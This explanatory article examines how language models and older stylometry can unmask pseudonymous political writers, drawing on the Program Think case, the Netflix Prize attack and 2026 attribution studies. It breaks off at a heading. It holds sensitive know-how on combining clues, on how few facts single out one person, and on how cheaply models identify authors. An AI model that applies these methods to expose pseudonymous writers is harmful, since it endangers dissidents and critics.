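# Machine-learning deanonymisation and pseudonymous political speech: how the risk compares with other ways anonymity online is lost

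## What hides the author of a pseudonymous political account

Many people who write about politics online use a pseudonym, a lasting name other than their legal one. Readers can see that the posts share an author but are not told who that person is. Deanonymisation means connecting such an account, or an unsigned text, to the real person behind it. Governments, companies and private individuals have long had ways to do this, such as court orders and informers. Software can now do some of it from the writing alone, and large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots, trained on huge quantities of text) have made it cheaper to try on many accounts at once. How much this changes a writer's risk depends on what was protecting their identity before.

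### The author of Program Think

Program Think was a Chinese blog that started in January 2009 with posts about programming. Within months its author was writing about politics and publishing guides to getting round China's internet censorship, and by 2021 the blog had more than 700 posts. A 2016 project collected public data on the connections between Communist Party leaders and their wealthy relatives. The author wrote from inside China and took care to hide their identity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, quotes the author's explanation for having stayed safe: "I am more experienced in concealing identities."

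Ruan Xiaohuan, an information security engineer, published his last blog post on 9 May 2021, and police took him from his flat in Shanghai the next day. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' case record, *Ruan Xiaohuan*, they held him incommunicado for 21 months before a court sentenced him to seven years in prison for inciting subversion of state power. A higher court upheld the sentence in December 2024, in a session that lasted seven minutes according to China Digital Times' *Quote of the Day, as Blogger's Prison Sentence is Confirmed*. ChinaAid's *A Silent Blogger Was Ultimately Sentenced* (2025) reported that he was moved to Shanghai's Tilanqiao Prison in July 2025.

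The evidence that Ruan wrote Program Think is strong, but the Chinese authorities have never publicly said that he did. The judgment mentions more than a hundred seditious articles but no blog, and CNN could not confirm the match, as Gan reported in *An influential Chinese blogger disappeared from the internet* (2023). The identification comes mainly from his wife, Bei Zhenying, who says she learned of the blog only after the sentencing, when she searched for news of missing Chinese bloggers. The posts had stopped the day before his arrest, and a lull in posting matched an illness that had kept him in bed. She also recognised the tone and the film quotations, and she told Radio Free Asia that he "basically admits" writing the posts, according to Gao in *Shanghai court jails blogger for seven years over 'subversive' posts*. CPJ lists him as the author.

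Nobody outside the Chinese state knows how the police found Ruan. According to VICE's *An Anonymous Critic Played Cat and Mouse with Beijing for 12 Years*, an unnamed social media user compared several leaked databases and linked Program Think's public Gmail address to a company email address that Ruan had once used. The user thought the police might have done the same. ChinaAid's unnamed sources say only that police were monitoring him from early 2021.

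### Five paths to a name

A pseudonymous account has several layers of protection, and each holds its own path to the author's name. Ruan's case touches all of them.

- The text itself carries habits of style, facts about the writer's life, and dates. Bei needed little more than the public posts and her own memory.
- The platform and the email provider keep account records, such as sign-up details and log-in times. Program Think's author reported two attempts by state hackers on the Gmail account.
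- The network connection runs through an internet provider that knows whose line it is. Bei remembers the home internet becoming unstable about a year before the arrest, although nobody has shown that the police caused it.
- The device may hold drafts, passwords and open sessions. Ruan's laptop was running when the police came, and they kept it on all the way to the station so as to seize all of its data.
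- Other people may know. Ruan seems to have closed this path almost completely by not telling even his wife, which had a cost of its own: she told CNN that she would have found him human rights lawyers straight away had she known.

A failure in any one of these layers is enough to expose the author. A writer who disguises their style perfectly but registers with a personal phone number has gained very little, as has one who registers anonymously but writes in a recognisable style. This makes it hard to stay hidden under one name for many years. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the five layers has a 95% chance of holding through a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is then about 77% over one year and less than 5% over twelve.

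In practice the layers aren't independent, and a pursuer can combine evidence from two of them even if neither is enough alone to identify the author. Dark Reading's *How Anonymous Are Your Online Posts?*, a 2012 trade press report on research into stylometry (identifying an author by measurable habits of writing), describes how this could work. The software produces a shortlist of possible authors. Investigators then obtain a suspect's log-in and log-out times from a service provider and compare them with the times of the posts.

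### Linking and naming

A pseudonym identifies an author's posts as the work of one person, whereas in a fully anonymous forum no identifier distinguishes one member from another. People often call both kinds of author "anonymous", but *Trust me, I have a Ph.D* (2020), a study of online communities, describes pseudonymity as a middle ground between full anonymity and full openness. A pseudonym lets a writer build a reputation and a following, but it also gives a pursuer every post made under it, while an unsigned leaflet gives only one text. A remark about the weather in 2012 and a complaint about a former employer in 2019 may be harmless separately, but they are much less so when read together.

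Linking means showing that two accounts or texts belong to the same person, whether or not anyone knows that person's legal name. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) distinguish three tasks in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. A pursuer might start from an account and look for the person behind it, as someone trying to expose a critic would. They might instead start from a known person and look for that person's hidden account, as a stalker would, or an employer who suspects a particular member of staff. Or they might try to link pseudonymous accounts to each other across platforms or periods.

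Linking accounts to each other doesn't by itself reveal a name, but it combines whatever each account gives away, and if one of them leads to a person, they all do. The theory about Program Think's Gmail address, for example, involves a link between two email addresses, one of which already belonged to a known engineer.

### How few facts single out one person

Picking one person out of everyone alive takes about 33 bits of information. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Thirty-three halvings are enough because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the world's population.

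Real facts rarely split people in half, and a rare fact gives more information than a common one. EFF calculates the information in bits as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the chance that the fact is true of a random person. A birthday (the day, without the year) is true of about one person in 365, so it gives 8.5 bits. The table applies the formula to four facts about an imaginary blogger, using EFF's figures for Moscow and for a 2007 world population of 6.6 billion. The job in the last row is made up.

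| What the posts reveal | Bits | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 6.6 billion |
| Lives in Moscow | 9.3 | 10.5 million |
| Has a birthday on 2 January | 8.5 | about 28,800 |
| Is a woman | 1 | about 14,400 |
| Has a job that one resident in 10,000 has | 13.3 | one or two |

None of these looks like a confession, and a writer could easily let all four slip over several years of posting.

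The bits add up like this only when the facts are independent. Someone who knows a blogger's birthday learns nothing from her star sign. When facts overlap only partly, the second still adds some information. EFF calculates that "Capricorn" is worth 3.58 bits by itself, but only 1.63 to someone who already knows that the person was born in December. The sum in the table is somewhat too high because jobs and gender are often correlated.

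*33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that campaigners overuse the figure to argue that virtually all information should count as personally identifying. The objection has some force, because the calculation gives the amount of information that singles a person out, which is a step short of naming them. To identify the person, the pursuer also needs a record that links those facts to a name, such as a staff directory or a professional networking profile. If no such record exists or the pursuer cannot get access to it, a unique description may not reveal who the author is.

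The 33 bits are also close to a worst case for the pursuer, who seldom has to start with the whole world. The number of bits needed depends on the candidate pool, the set of people or accounts that might include the author. A company that is sure an anonymous critic is one of its 2,000 employees needs only 11 bits. Department, gender and a rough length of service might well supply them.

### Cost as protection, and how to score a method

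Although so little information is enough to identify someone, pseudonyms have worked, mainly because finding the person behind one took a lot of work. An investigator had to read hundreds of posts, note the stray facts, guess which records to search and check the results by hand. Lawyers and privacy researchers use the term "practical obscurity" for cases like this, where identification is possible but takes too much work to attempt on most people.

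Practical obscurity has always protected some authors more than others. A security service that badly wants to identify one blogger will pay for the hours, so obscurity can't have done much for Program Think once the blog was well known. It does far more for someone who complains about a ministry to 200 followers. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models have ended this protection, mostly by lowering the price of identifying people. The models use the same clues a skilled human would notice. In the researchers' tests, the search agent, a language model with web access, cost between $1 and $4 per profile. At that rate, trying to identify ten thousand accounts would cost between $10,000 and $40,000, which a mid-sized company or a determined private group could afford.

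A method can name the wrong person, so its answers are judged by precision and recall. Precision is the share of its identifications that are correct, and recall is the share of identifiable people whom it correctly identifies. If a method could in principle identify all 100 authors in a group, but names only 10, nine of them correctly, and gives no answer for the other 90, its precision is 90% (9 of 10) and its recall is 9% (9 of 100).

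Setting the method to answer only when it is very confident usually raises precision and lowers recall. Low recall protects most of the authors in the example, but many people could still be identified on a large platform. With the same scores, a run on a million accounts would correctly name 90,000 people and attach the wrong name to 10,000 accounts, assuming every author is in the candidate pool. When many authors are not in the pool, the method has fewer right answers to find and just as many chances to make a mistake, so precision drops.

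### The argument over unsigned politics

Political writers concealed their identities long before the internet. In 1787 and 1788, New York newspapers printed 85 essays by Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay in favour of the new US Constitution, signed "Publius". According to the Library of Congress's *The Federalist Papers*, no edition named the author of each essay until 1818. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace were still trying to work out who wrote the disputed essays.

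The US Supreme Court relied on that history in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax at a public meeting. Some were unsigned, and Ohio fined her $100 under a law that required a name and address on campaign literature. The Court struck the law down in April 1995 by 7 votes to 2 (Education Week, 1995). Ohio had argued that the law deterred fraud and libel, and that a name helps voters to judge a message. According to the Federal Election Commission's summary, *McIntyre v. Ohio*, the majority answered that Ohio already had other laws against fraud and libel, and that a private citizen's name means nothing to a reader who doesn't know her. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that anonymity "is a shield from the tyranny of the majority". The Court still accepted compulsory disclosure of campaign money.

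Scalia's (1995) dissent in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* remains a good statement of the case against protecting anonymous political speech. He argued that people who have to sign a document are much less likely to lie in it. Most smears are not false enough to break any law, but people are reluctant to put their names on them. Anonymity also makes it easy to publish something vile and let readers blame the other side. Scalia added that the Court's earlier decisions already exempted people who could show a reasonable probability of threats or reprisals, and that McIntyre, who had signed some of her leaflets, showed no sign of fearing any. This last point is persuasive for Ohio in 1988. It is much weaker where the state that would grant the exemption is also making the threats, as it would have been for Program Think.

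The internet has made the problems that worried Scalia bigger. *Measuring Offensive Speech in Online Political Discourse* (Nithyanand, Schaffner and Gill, 2017) starts from the concern that pseudonyms loosen people's inhibitions, making political discussion more aggressive and leading the targets of abuse to censor themselves. It measures offensive language in 168 million comments by more than 7 million pseudonymous accounts on the discussion site Reddit. The study compares political comments with general ones on the same site, so it can't show how much of the abuse comes from pseudonymity. Covert propaganda is a separate problem, in which one operator can run many accounts and pass them off as a crowd. Governments do this too, and Program Think's author suspected that state employees were flooding the blog's comments. The linking of accounts that endangers a dissident could also expose such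 an operation.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist who is gay, accepts most of these costs but still favours anonymity in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. For most of American history, she writes, gay people could hardly have described their lives under their own names, and she would rather put up with abuse and propaganda than lose what people can only safely say anonymously. Governments, however, are restricting anonymity. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025*, an annual survey by a US democracy organisation, calls online anonymity "an essential enabler for freedom of expression" and warns of a crisis as both democracies and autocracies require identity checks for some sites, in some cases to protect children.

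*McIntyre* limits what an American government can force a speaker to disclose, but it doesn't stop a reader from working out the name independently. Dark Reading noted in 2012 that if software could identify who wrote an anonymous post, nobody would need to go to court to make a provider unmask the writer.

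## Recognising an author from the writing itself

People make thousands of small choices when they write, mostly without noticing, and each person makes them in fairly steady proportions. In stylometry, a program counts how often each known author uses certain words, punctuation marks and sentence patterns, then looks for the author whose profile of counts best fits an unsigned text. Researchers worked this way for about sixty years. Studies in 2025 found that language models could name famous authors from a single text, without any profiles to compare it with, but had trouble with less popular authors. In 2026 the models became much better at this and could name many people who aren't famous.

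### Counting small habits

In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?*, a 2012 blog post about his own research, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan illustrates the older approach with the words "since" and "because". The two words are often interchangeable, and some people pick "since" more often than others. Suppose author A picks "since" 30% of the time and author B 60% of the time. Of ten such choices in an unsigned text, three are "since" and seven are "because".

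If A wrote the text, the probability of those ten choices in that order is 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022. If B wrote it, the probability is 0.6³ × 0.4⁷, or about 0.00035. The first number is about 6.3 times the second, so if no other evidence favours either suspect, the odds are about 6.3 to 1 that A wrote it. This is log₂ 6.3, or about 2.65, bits of evidence.

This is a lot of information for one pair of words, because the two invented authors differ by a factor of two. If A picked "since" 45% of the time and B 50%, the same text would favour A by only 1.4 to 1, or about half a bit. Narayanan estimates that one such marker typically yields under 1 bit. Picking one author out of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits, and even then the right author is only as likely as the other 99,999 combined.

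The bits from different habits can't simply be added up, because habits overlap. If writers who prefer "since" also tend to prefer "whilst", the second preference adds little information to the first. A short text also contains few examples of any one habit. The solution is to count many habits at once. Narayanan told WNYC Studios that his method depended on combining hundreds or thousands of markers, ranging from the frequency of punctuation characters to a full grammatical analysis of sentences.

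The first famous success of modern stylometry involved two candidate authors, so choosing between them took only one bit of information. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, studied 12 *Federalist* essays whose authorship was disputed between Hamilton and Madison. Obvious measures such as sentence length failed, since the two men averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence. Words like "war" were unreliable because their frequency depends on the subject. Mosteller and Wallace therefore relied mainly on filler words such as "by", "to" and "an", which a writer uses at a similar rate whatever the subject.

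The best single word Mosteller and Wallace found for telling Hamilton's Federalist essays from Madison's was "upon". Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. If the word turns up at random at a steady rate, Madison is about 290 times as likely as Hamilton to write a 2,000-word essay without it, so its absence alone gives more than eight bits of evidence for Madison.

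Mosteller and Wallace also picked and weighted their words on about half of the essays of known authorship, then checked them on the other half. This precaution matters for every later study because the words that look best on the texts used to choose them usually do worse on new ones. According to Time, the final comparison used 30 key words. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison had written all 12 essays.

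### Finding one blogger among 100,000

By 2012 stylometry could distinguish about 300 authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised that to 100,000. Their program turned each blog post into about 1,200 numbers, such as the frequency of words in capitals and the number of words that occur only once. To keep subject matter out, the researchers counted no individual words except filler words. They also removed signatures and anything else the blogger might not have typed. An algorithm then learned what distinguished each blogger's posts from everyone else's.

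In the main test, the researchers took three posts from a blog, treated them as anonymous, and had the program rank all 100,000 blogs as possible sources. The top guess was right in over 20% of cases, and the right blog was among the top 20 in about 35%. A person could check a list of 20 by hand, using the subject matter that the program had ignored. Bloggers had an average of 20 known posts, and the program identified those with 40 to 50 in 30% to 35% of cases.

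The researchers also let the program abstain when it had low confidence in its best match, which raised precision from 20% to over 80% but halved recall. If the program always guesses, it identifies about 20,000 of the 100,000 bloggers correctly and 80,000 wrongly. If it answers only when confident, it identifies about 10,000 correctly and 2,500 wrongly, and gives no answer for the rest. Someone trying to expose one particular critic might prefer the first version, since even a weak guess gives them somewhere to look, but the second is much better for searching many accounts for any critics at all.

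These tests compare a blog with itself, which makes the method look more accurate than it would be against a more realistic target, such as someone with a signed blog about cooking and an unsigned one about politics. Narayanan and colleagues found about 2,000 pairs of blogs with the same owner, through Google profiles that listed more than one blog. They treated one blog of each pair as anonymous and searched for the other among the remaining 99,999. The top guess was right about 12% of the time. Letting the program abstain raised precision to just over 50% but again halved recall, so it named the right author for about 6% of the blogs and the wrong one for nearly as many.

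Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, tested how well authors can be identified within and across different kinds of site. Their methods identified 83.5% of authors when the known and unknown texts came from the same kind of site, but 34.3% when they came from different kinds, such as a blog and a Twitter feed. The candidate pools were small, because the researchers found that more than 50 authors required too much computation. Twitter's 140-character limit made people drop and abbreviate words, and writers also adjust their tone to the audience.

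Overdorf and Greenstadt mention a White House staff member who ran an abrasive anonymous Twitter account for over two years. The employer might have had many of the suspects' emails but few of their tweets. A pursuer can partly correct for differences between how someone writes emails and tweets by studying how other people's writing changes between the two. The best such corrections raised accuracy to as much as 70%.

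All of these methods need a candidate pool with writing samples from each candidate, and in the main tests the right author was always in the pool. They were little help to a pursuer who had one unsigned essay and no suspects, and for a while language models didn't change that much. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, that could search the web for the possible authors of news articles. The agent listed 20 candidates for each of 1,000 articles, and the true author was on the list for 1.2% of them. With a prepared database of authors and sample articles, this rose to 78.1%.

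### One text and no list of suspects

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it signed with a name or a username. This training also leads it to associate those names with particular subjects, opinions and turns of phrase. These associations stay in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A user can then paste in a text and ask who wrote it, without supplying a list of possible authors or samples of their writing.

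In April 2026 Kelsey Piper, the journalist who defends anonymity in The Argument, tested this on Claude Opus 4.7, a new AI model from Anthropic. From 125 words of an unpublished draft about a foreign political TV series, the model identified Piper as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different well-known blogger. Opus 4.7 also identified Piper from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay written 15 years earlier and about 500 words of a fantasy novel. A week before, the previous version of the model had firmly attributed the film review to someone else.

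Others soon tried it on their own writing. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that Tom Chivers, a journalist at the news site, got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is a weaker test because the published book may be in the training data with his name on it.

In the blog post *Claude knows who you are*, a self-described very minor internet personality reports giving Claude a new description of a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which he had written at most a few passing comments. Claude reliably named him, though it said it didn't know who he was when he asked it directly. His prompt told the model that it had recognised him before, which may have encouraged a guess, but the same prompt without the description didn't produce his name.

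One of several possible explanations for these results, other than writing style, is that the model saw the user's account details. Piper used a private chat mode, had a friend run the test on his own computer, and repeated it through the API, which lets programs send text to a model directly. The answer was the same each time. One of The Argument's readers at first got other names, most of them writers listed in the reader's own chat settings. After the reader deleted the list, the model consistently answered "Kelsey Piper". Account settings can therefore change the answer, but they don't explain why the model named Piper.

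The model could also have recognised Piper from the subject matter. Piper concedes that the first draft was clearly the opening of a political column and that the application essay mentioned competitive debating, a hobby the model could have connected with the adult writer. The film review and the fantasy novel are harder to explain this way.

Another reader suspected that Claude had learned that Piper asks AI systems to guess authors, which would make "Kelsey Piper" a good first guess whenever a text sounded roughly right. Piper's own results provide some evidence for this. When Piper pasted in messages from a close friend with little public writing, Claude failed to name the friend and guessed Piper or another member of the same chat group. Piper attributes this to friends picking up each other's writing habits. One person's experiments aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

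These tests can't show how often the method works. Only a few authors took part, and those the model recognised had the most reason to write about it. Piper found that Claude couldn't identify friends who had published little under their own names.

### Fifteen thousand unsigned reviews

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a large scale in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave each model one text and asked for the author's name, a list of the evidence and a level of confidence. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. The researchers used the API to keep account details away from the models. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model had quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that the account holder had written.

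The largest set of texts was 15,136 peer reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Researchers review one another's papers for such conferences, which hide reviewers' names so that they can criticise freely. Nobody had ever published these reviews, even anonymously. Hal Daumé III, who co-chaired the conference's review programme and is one of the study's authors, ran this part with the approval of his university's ethics board, and the other researchers never saw the reviews. Most of the 3,342 reviewers had published elsewhere under their own names, so a model could have been trained on their other writing without having been trained on these reviews.

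The table gives the percentage of texts whose author each model named. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are versions of Anthropic's Claude, Argon belongs to Google's Gemini 4 family, and Sol is a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.1. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models anyone can download.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Argon (Google) | Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
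| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Unpublished reviews by six researchers (398) | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public reviews from 47 journals (1,559) | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| New papers on language processing (120) | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Short stories and novel excerpts (206) | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

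The ICML figures allow for a shortened first name or a missing middle name. If the name has to match exactly, Fable 5.2 scores 50.2%. For the papers, the name of any co-author counted as correct. The score on journal reviews is low partly because a detection program judged about half of them to be AI-written, and the models could almost never identify who was behind those. On the rest, Fable 5.2 reached 39%. Fable 5.2 ran at high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, while Opus 5.5, Argon and Sol ran at medium. Even so, progress is fast. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote nearly twice as many Reddit comments as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

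A pursuer with a list of suspects would do even better. ICML publishes the names of most of its reviewers, and when the researchers gave Fable 5.2 that list of 3,672 people for a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84% because some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the model picked the right person about nine times out of ten when the reviewer was on the list.

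The models could not have memorised the ICML reviews, which had not been published. For the public texts, the researchers used only writing that appeared after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. They chose the release date because the "knowledge cutoff" that companies announce usually covers only the main stage of training, and later stages may use newer text. Memorisation therefore cannot explain any of Opus 5.5's results, including its 17% on Reddit. It is slightly harder to rule out for Fable 5.2, which was released about ten days after the last texts were collected. But Fable 5.2's cutoff was in June, and its best results in the table are on the unpublished reviews.

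The researchers ran Fable 5.2 on the Reddit comments five times, and luck also made little difference. The model was right every time on 25% of the comments, wrong every time on 63%, and right only some of the time on the other 12%. Whether a model can name someone seems to depend mostly on the model and that person's writing. The study also found that confident wrong answers were rare.

### Usernames and legal names

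The Reddit test comes closest to ordinary pseudonymous writing. It used comments of at least 200 words from 32 of the site's forums. The researchers removed quoted passages, and left out comments that mentioned the writer's username, linked to personal pages or contained sensitive disclosures. How often Fable 5.2 got the username right depended on how much the account had posted in the same forum over a year:

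| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The overall figure of 31% overstates the risk to a typical user, because the busiest users contribute more comments and are easier to recognise. Fable 5.2 recognised 26% of the accounts at least once. It named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums because this helps their models write code.

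The model recovers only a username, which the site already prints above every comment. The test imitates a reader trying to link a comment of the same kind, posted unsigned or from a throwaway account, to the writer's established account. The study didn't check whether any of the accounts led to a legal name.

The ICML test, by contrast, recovered people's real names, but those people write professionally about the same specialist subject under those names. Neither test covers a blogger who criticises a government under a pseudonym and writes about something else under a legal name. The best evidence on that case is still Piper's and the jiu-jitsu writer's, which is suggestive but thin, and the finding that older methods become less accurate across genres. If a blogger has a very large pseudonymous archive, a model that has seen far more writing under the pseudonym than under the legal name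 might answer with the pseudonym.

### Whom the models recognise

Posting activity is only a rough guide to how much of someone's writing was in a model's training data, which AI companies don't let outsiders inspect. Desai and colleagues instead gave a model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. This rating predicted well whether the model could identify that person's writing. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 40 of the 71 stories by people it was at least moderately familiar with, but of only one of the other 135.

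Familiarity also predicted identification better than anything the researchers could measure from outside. When a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified is paired with one that it didn't, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating about 89% of the time, but is the more active one only 78% of the time. The ICML reviewers' publication and citation counts barely predicted whether Fable 5.2 would recognise them.

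A low rating doesn't guarantee safety. Opus 5.5 named the account behind 35 of 840 comments (4%) by Reddit users rated as barely known or unknown to it. The jiu-jitsu writer, unknown to Claude according to its own answer, may be a similar case. But fame makes identification almost certain. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed all 34 stories by writers whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the book review site Goodreads, but only 4% of the stories by writers with no profile there.

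Longer texts are easier to attribute, though 125 words were enough in Piper's case. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of the stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, with about 30 stories in each group.

More reasoning helps most with people the model knows slightly. On comments from Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest, though there were only 19 such accounts. Accuracy stayed near 90% on very familiar accounts, and on unfamiliar ones it was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. Desai and colleagues compare this to how reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones. If they are right, a lack of spending on the extra computation is part of what protects little-known writers today. The study's experiments on human authors cost an estimated $2,700 for 18,677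 texts and at least five models, or only a few cents per attempt.

Familiarity also lets a model write like the people it recognises. Researchers gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum of each of 565 Reddit accounts, had it write two comments in each account's style, and then asked the same model who had written them. It attributed at least one of the two fakes to the imitated account for 45% of the accounts that it rated familiar and had identified from real comments. The study didn't test whether human readers would be fooled, but someone who relies on a model to identify an author could blame the wrong person for text that someone else generated with a model.

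### Style or subject matter

The 2012 method was designed to ignore subject matter, so when it identified an author, it did so by style. Language models use whatever is in the text, and Desai and colleagues tried to work out how much of the models' accuracy comes from style and how much from subject matter.

Researchers tend to cite their own work, which is the most obvious clue to who wrote a peer review. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of those and in 17% of the others. Self-citation is therefore a strong but uncommon clue, and reviews containing it made up only about a quarter of the model's correct answers. The gap was smaller for the new research papers, at 72% for those that cited their authors' earlier work and 42% for those that didn't.

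A model might also identify an author from the topic, without recognising the writing. To measure this, the researchers took 34 recent papers that the detection program had classified as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords on each paper's topic and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher who worked on the problem. At least one of the two names was among the paper's authors in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% when they gave the model the title and abstract, and to 76% when they gave it the full text and asked who wrote it.

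Topic helps a lot in identifying a paper's author if it is described specifically enough, which five keywords don't do. It barely helps in identifying a reviewer. Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer 2% of the time from only the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% from the review itself. That makes sense, because many people could review a given paper, and which of them does is partly chance.

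Neither test isolates style. A full review contains the reviewer's habits of phrasing, but also their opinions about which methods are sound, which earlier papers matter and what the field has got wrong. The models' explanations suggest that they used this second kind of evidence. Fable 5.2's explanations mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier work more often when it was right about an ICML review, and the review's format more often when it was wrong.

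Explanations like these are weak evidence about how a model reached its answer. Piper found that Claude's reasons were often nonsense even when its answer was right, and suspected that it generated them afterwards. Desai and colleagues checked the claims in other models' explanations against web searches, which supported about 96% of the checkable ones. But a model could still have produced a true statement about a reviewer only after choosing the name.

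One of the study's examples does combine the two kinds of clue. A reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, whose name the journal had published, wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher" and commented on the Easterlin paradox, the finding that people don't become happier over the long run as their country gets richer. According to Fable 5.2's explanation, the comment narrowed the field to a few specialists, and British spelling with slightly non-native phrasing ruled out most of those. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer correctly, though it gave its answer a confidence of only 27%.

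## Linking a pseudonym to a person through the details in their posts

Even if no model recognises a writer's style, the posts still contain facts about the writer's life, and four such facts were almost enough to single out the imaginary Moscow blogger. In 2008 two computer scientists showed that a computer can find one person's record among hundreds of thousands using very little information about that person. Their method required data in neat tables, so it could not be used directly on blog posts. Language models have largely removed that requirement, because they can read ordinary posts, list the facts in them and search for people who fit.

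### The Netflix Prize attack

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. To help the contestants, it published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, roughly an eighth of its customers. It removed the subscribers' names but kept the film, the score from one to five, and the date of each rating. Netflix told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings, they probably couldn't reliably find their own records.

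*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes a program that can use a few facts about a person to find their record in an anonymised set of film ratings. Suppose a pursuer learns from a chat at work that a colleague liked certain films, and roughly when she saw them. The program scores every record by how well it matches these facts. A match on a rare film adds more to the score than a match on a popular one, in proportion to 1/log(*n*), where *n* is the number of subscribers who rated the film. A film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The program reports a match only if the best record's score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores (a measure of how widely they spread).

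To measure how much a pursuer has to know, the researchers took a few ratings from a subscriber's record, added errors to them, and searched the dataset for the original record. Eight ratings with dates accurate to two weeks singled out 99% of subscribers, even if two of the eight were completely wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. So few ratings suffice because most subscribers' viewing histories had no close match among the other 480,000.

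This only finds the right row in a table without names. To attach names, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix records with ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their real names. They tried only a few dozen IMDb users, because the site's terms restricted automated copying, and found two who matched a Netflix record. For those two, the best-matching record was 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the second-best, compared with no more than 2 for nearly all the other users. The researchers had no way to confirm the matches, and the sample was too small to show how many subscribers were at risk. But one of the matched records contained ratings of political and religious films that suggested opinions the person's public ratings did not.

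Narayanan and Shmatikov also pointed out that once a viewing history is tied to someone's real name, that person can start a new pseudonym and still give themselves away by discussing the same films.

The attack no longer takes a specialist. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated it on pools of 1,000 subscribers, using AI agents given only plain-language instructions. With four or more ratings, the agents did about as well as the 2008 method. With only two, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right subscriber 79.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did so 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method.

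### From posts to facts

The Netflix attack needed two tables of data to match. To identify a political blogger in the same way, somebody first had to read the posts and pick out the facts. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, showed that language models could do this. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each user, including location, age, occupation and income. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, got 85.5% of the facts right on its first guess. In an example the researchers made up, a user complains about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the user in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

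The researchers worked out the "right" answers by reading the accounts themselves, so the 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful human readers. Unlike the models, those readers could see which forum each comment came from and look up difficult cases online. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost about a hundredth as much as the human readers and worked 240 times as fast.

After a commercial tool removed place names and other identifying words from the comments, GPT-4 still got the commenter's location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

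Personal details inferred from someone's posts don't necessarily reveal their name. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du and colleagues (2025) describe a system that automatically collects posts from pseudonymous Reddit and Twitter accounts and builds profiles from them. According to Lermen and colleagues, the system extracted personal details with 85% to 92% accuracy, but identifying the people still required manual LinkedIn searches.

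### One invented account in four stages

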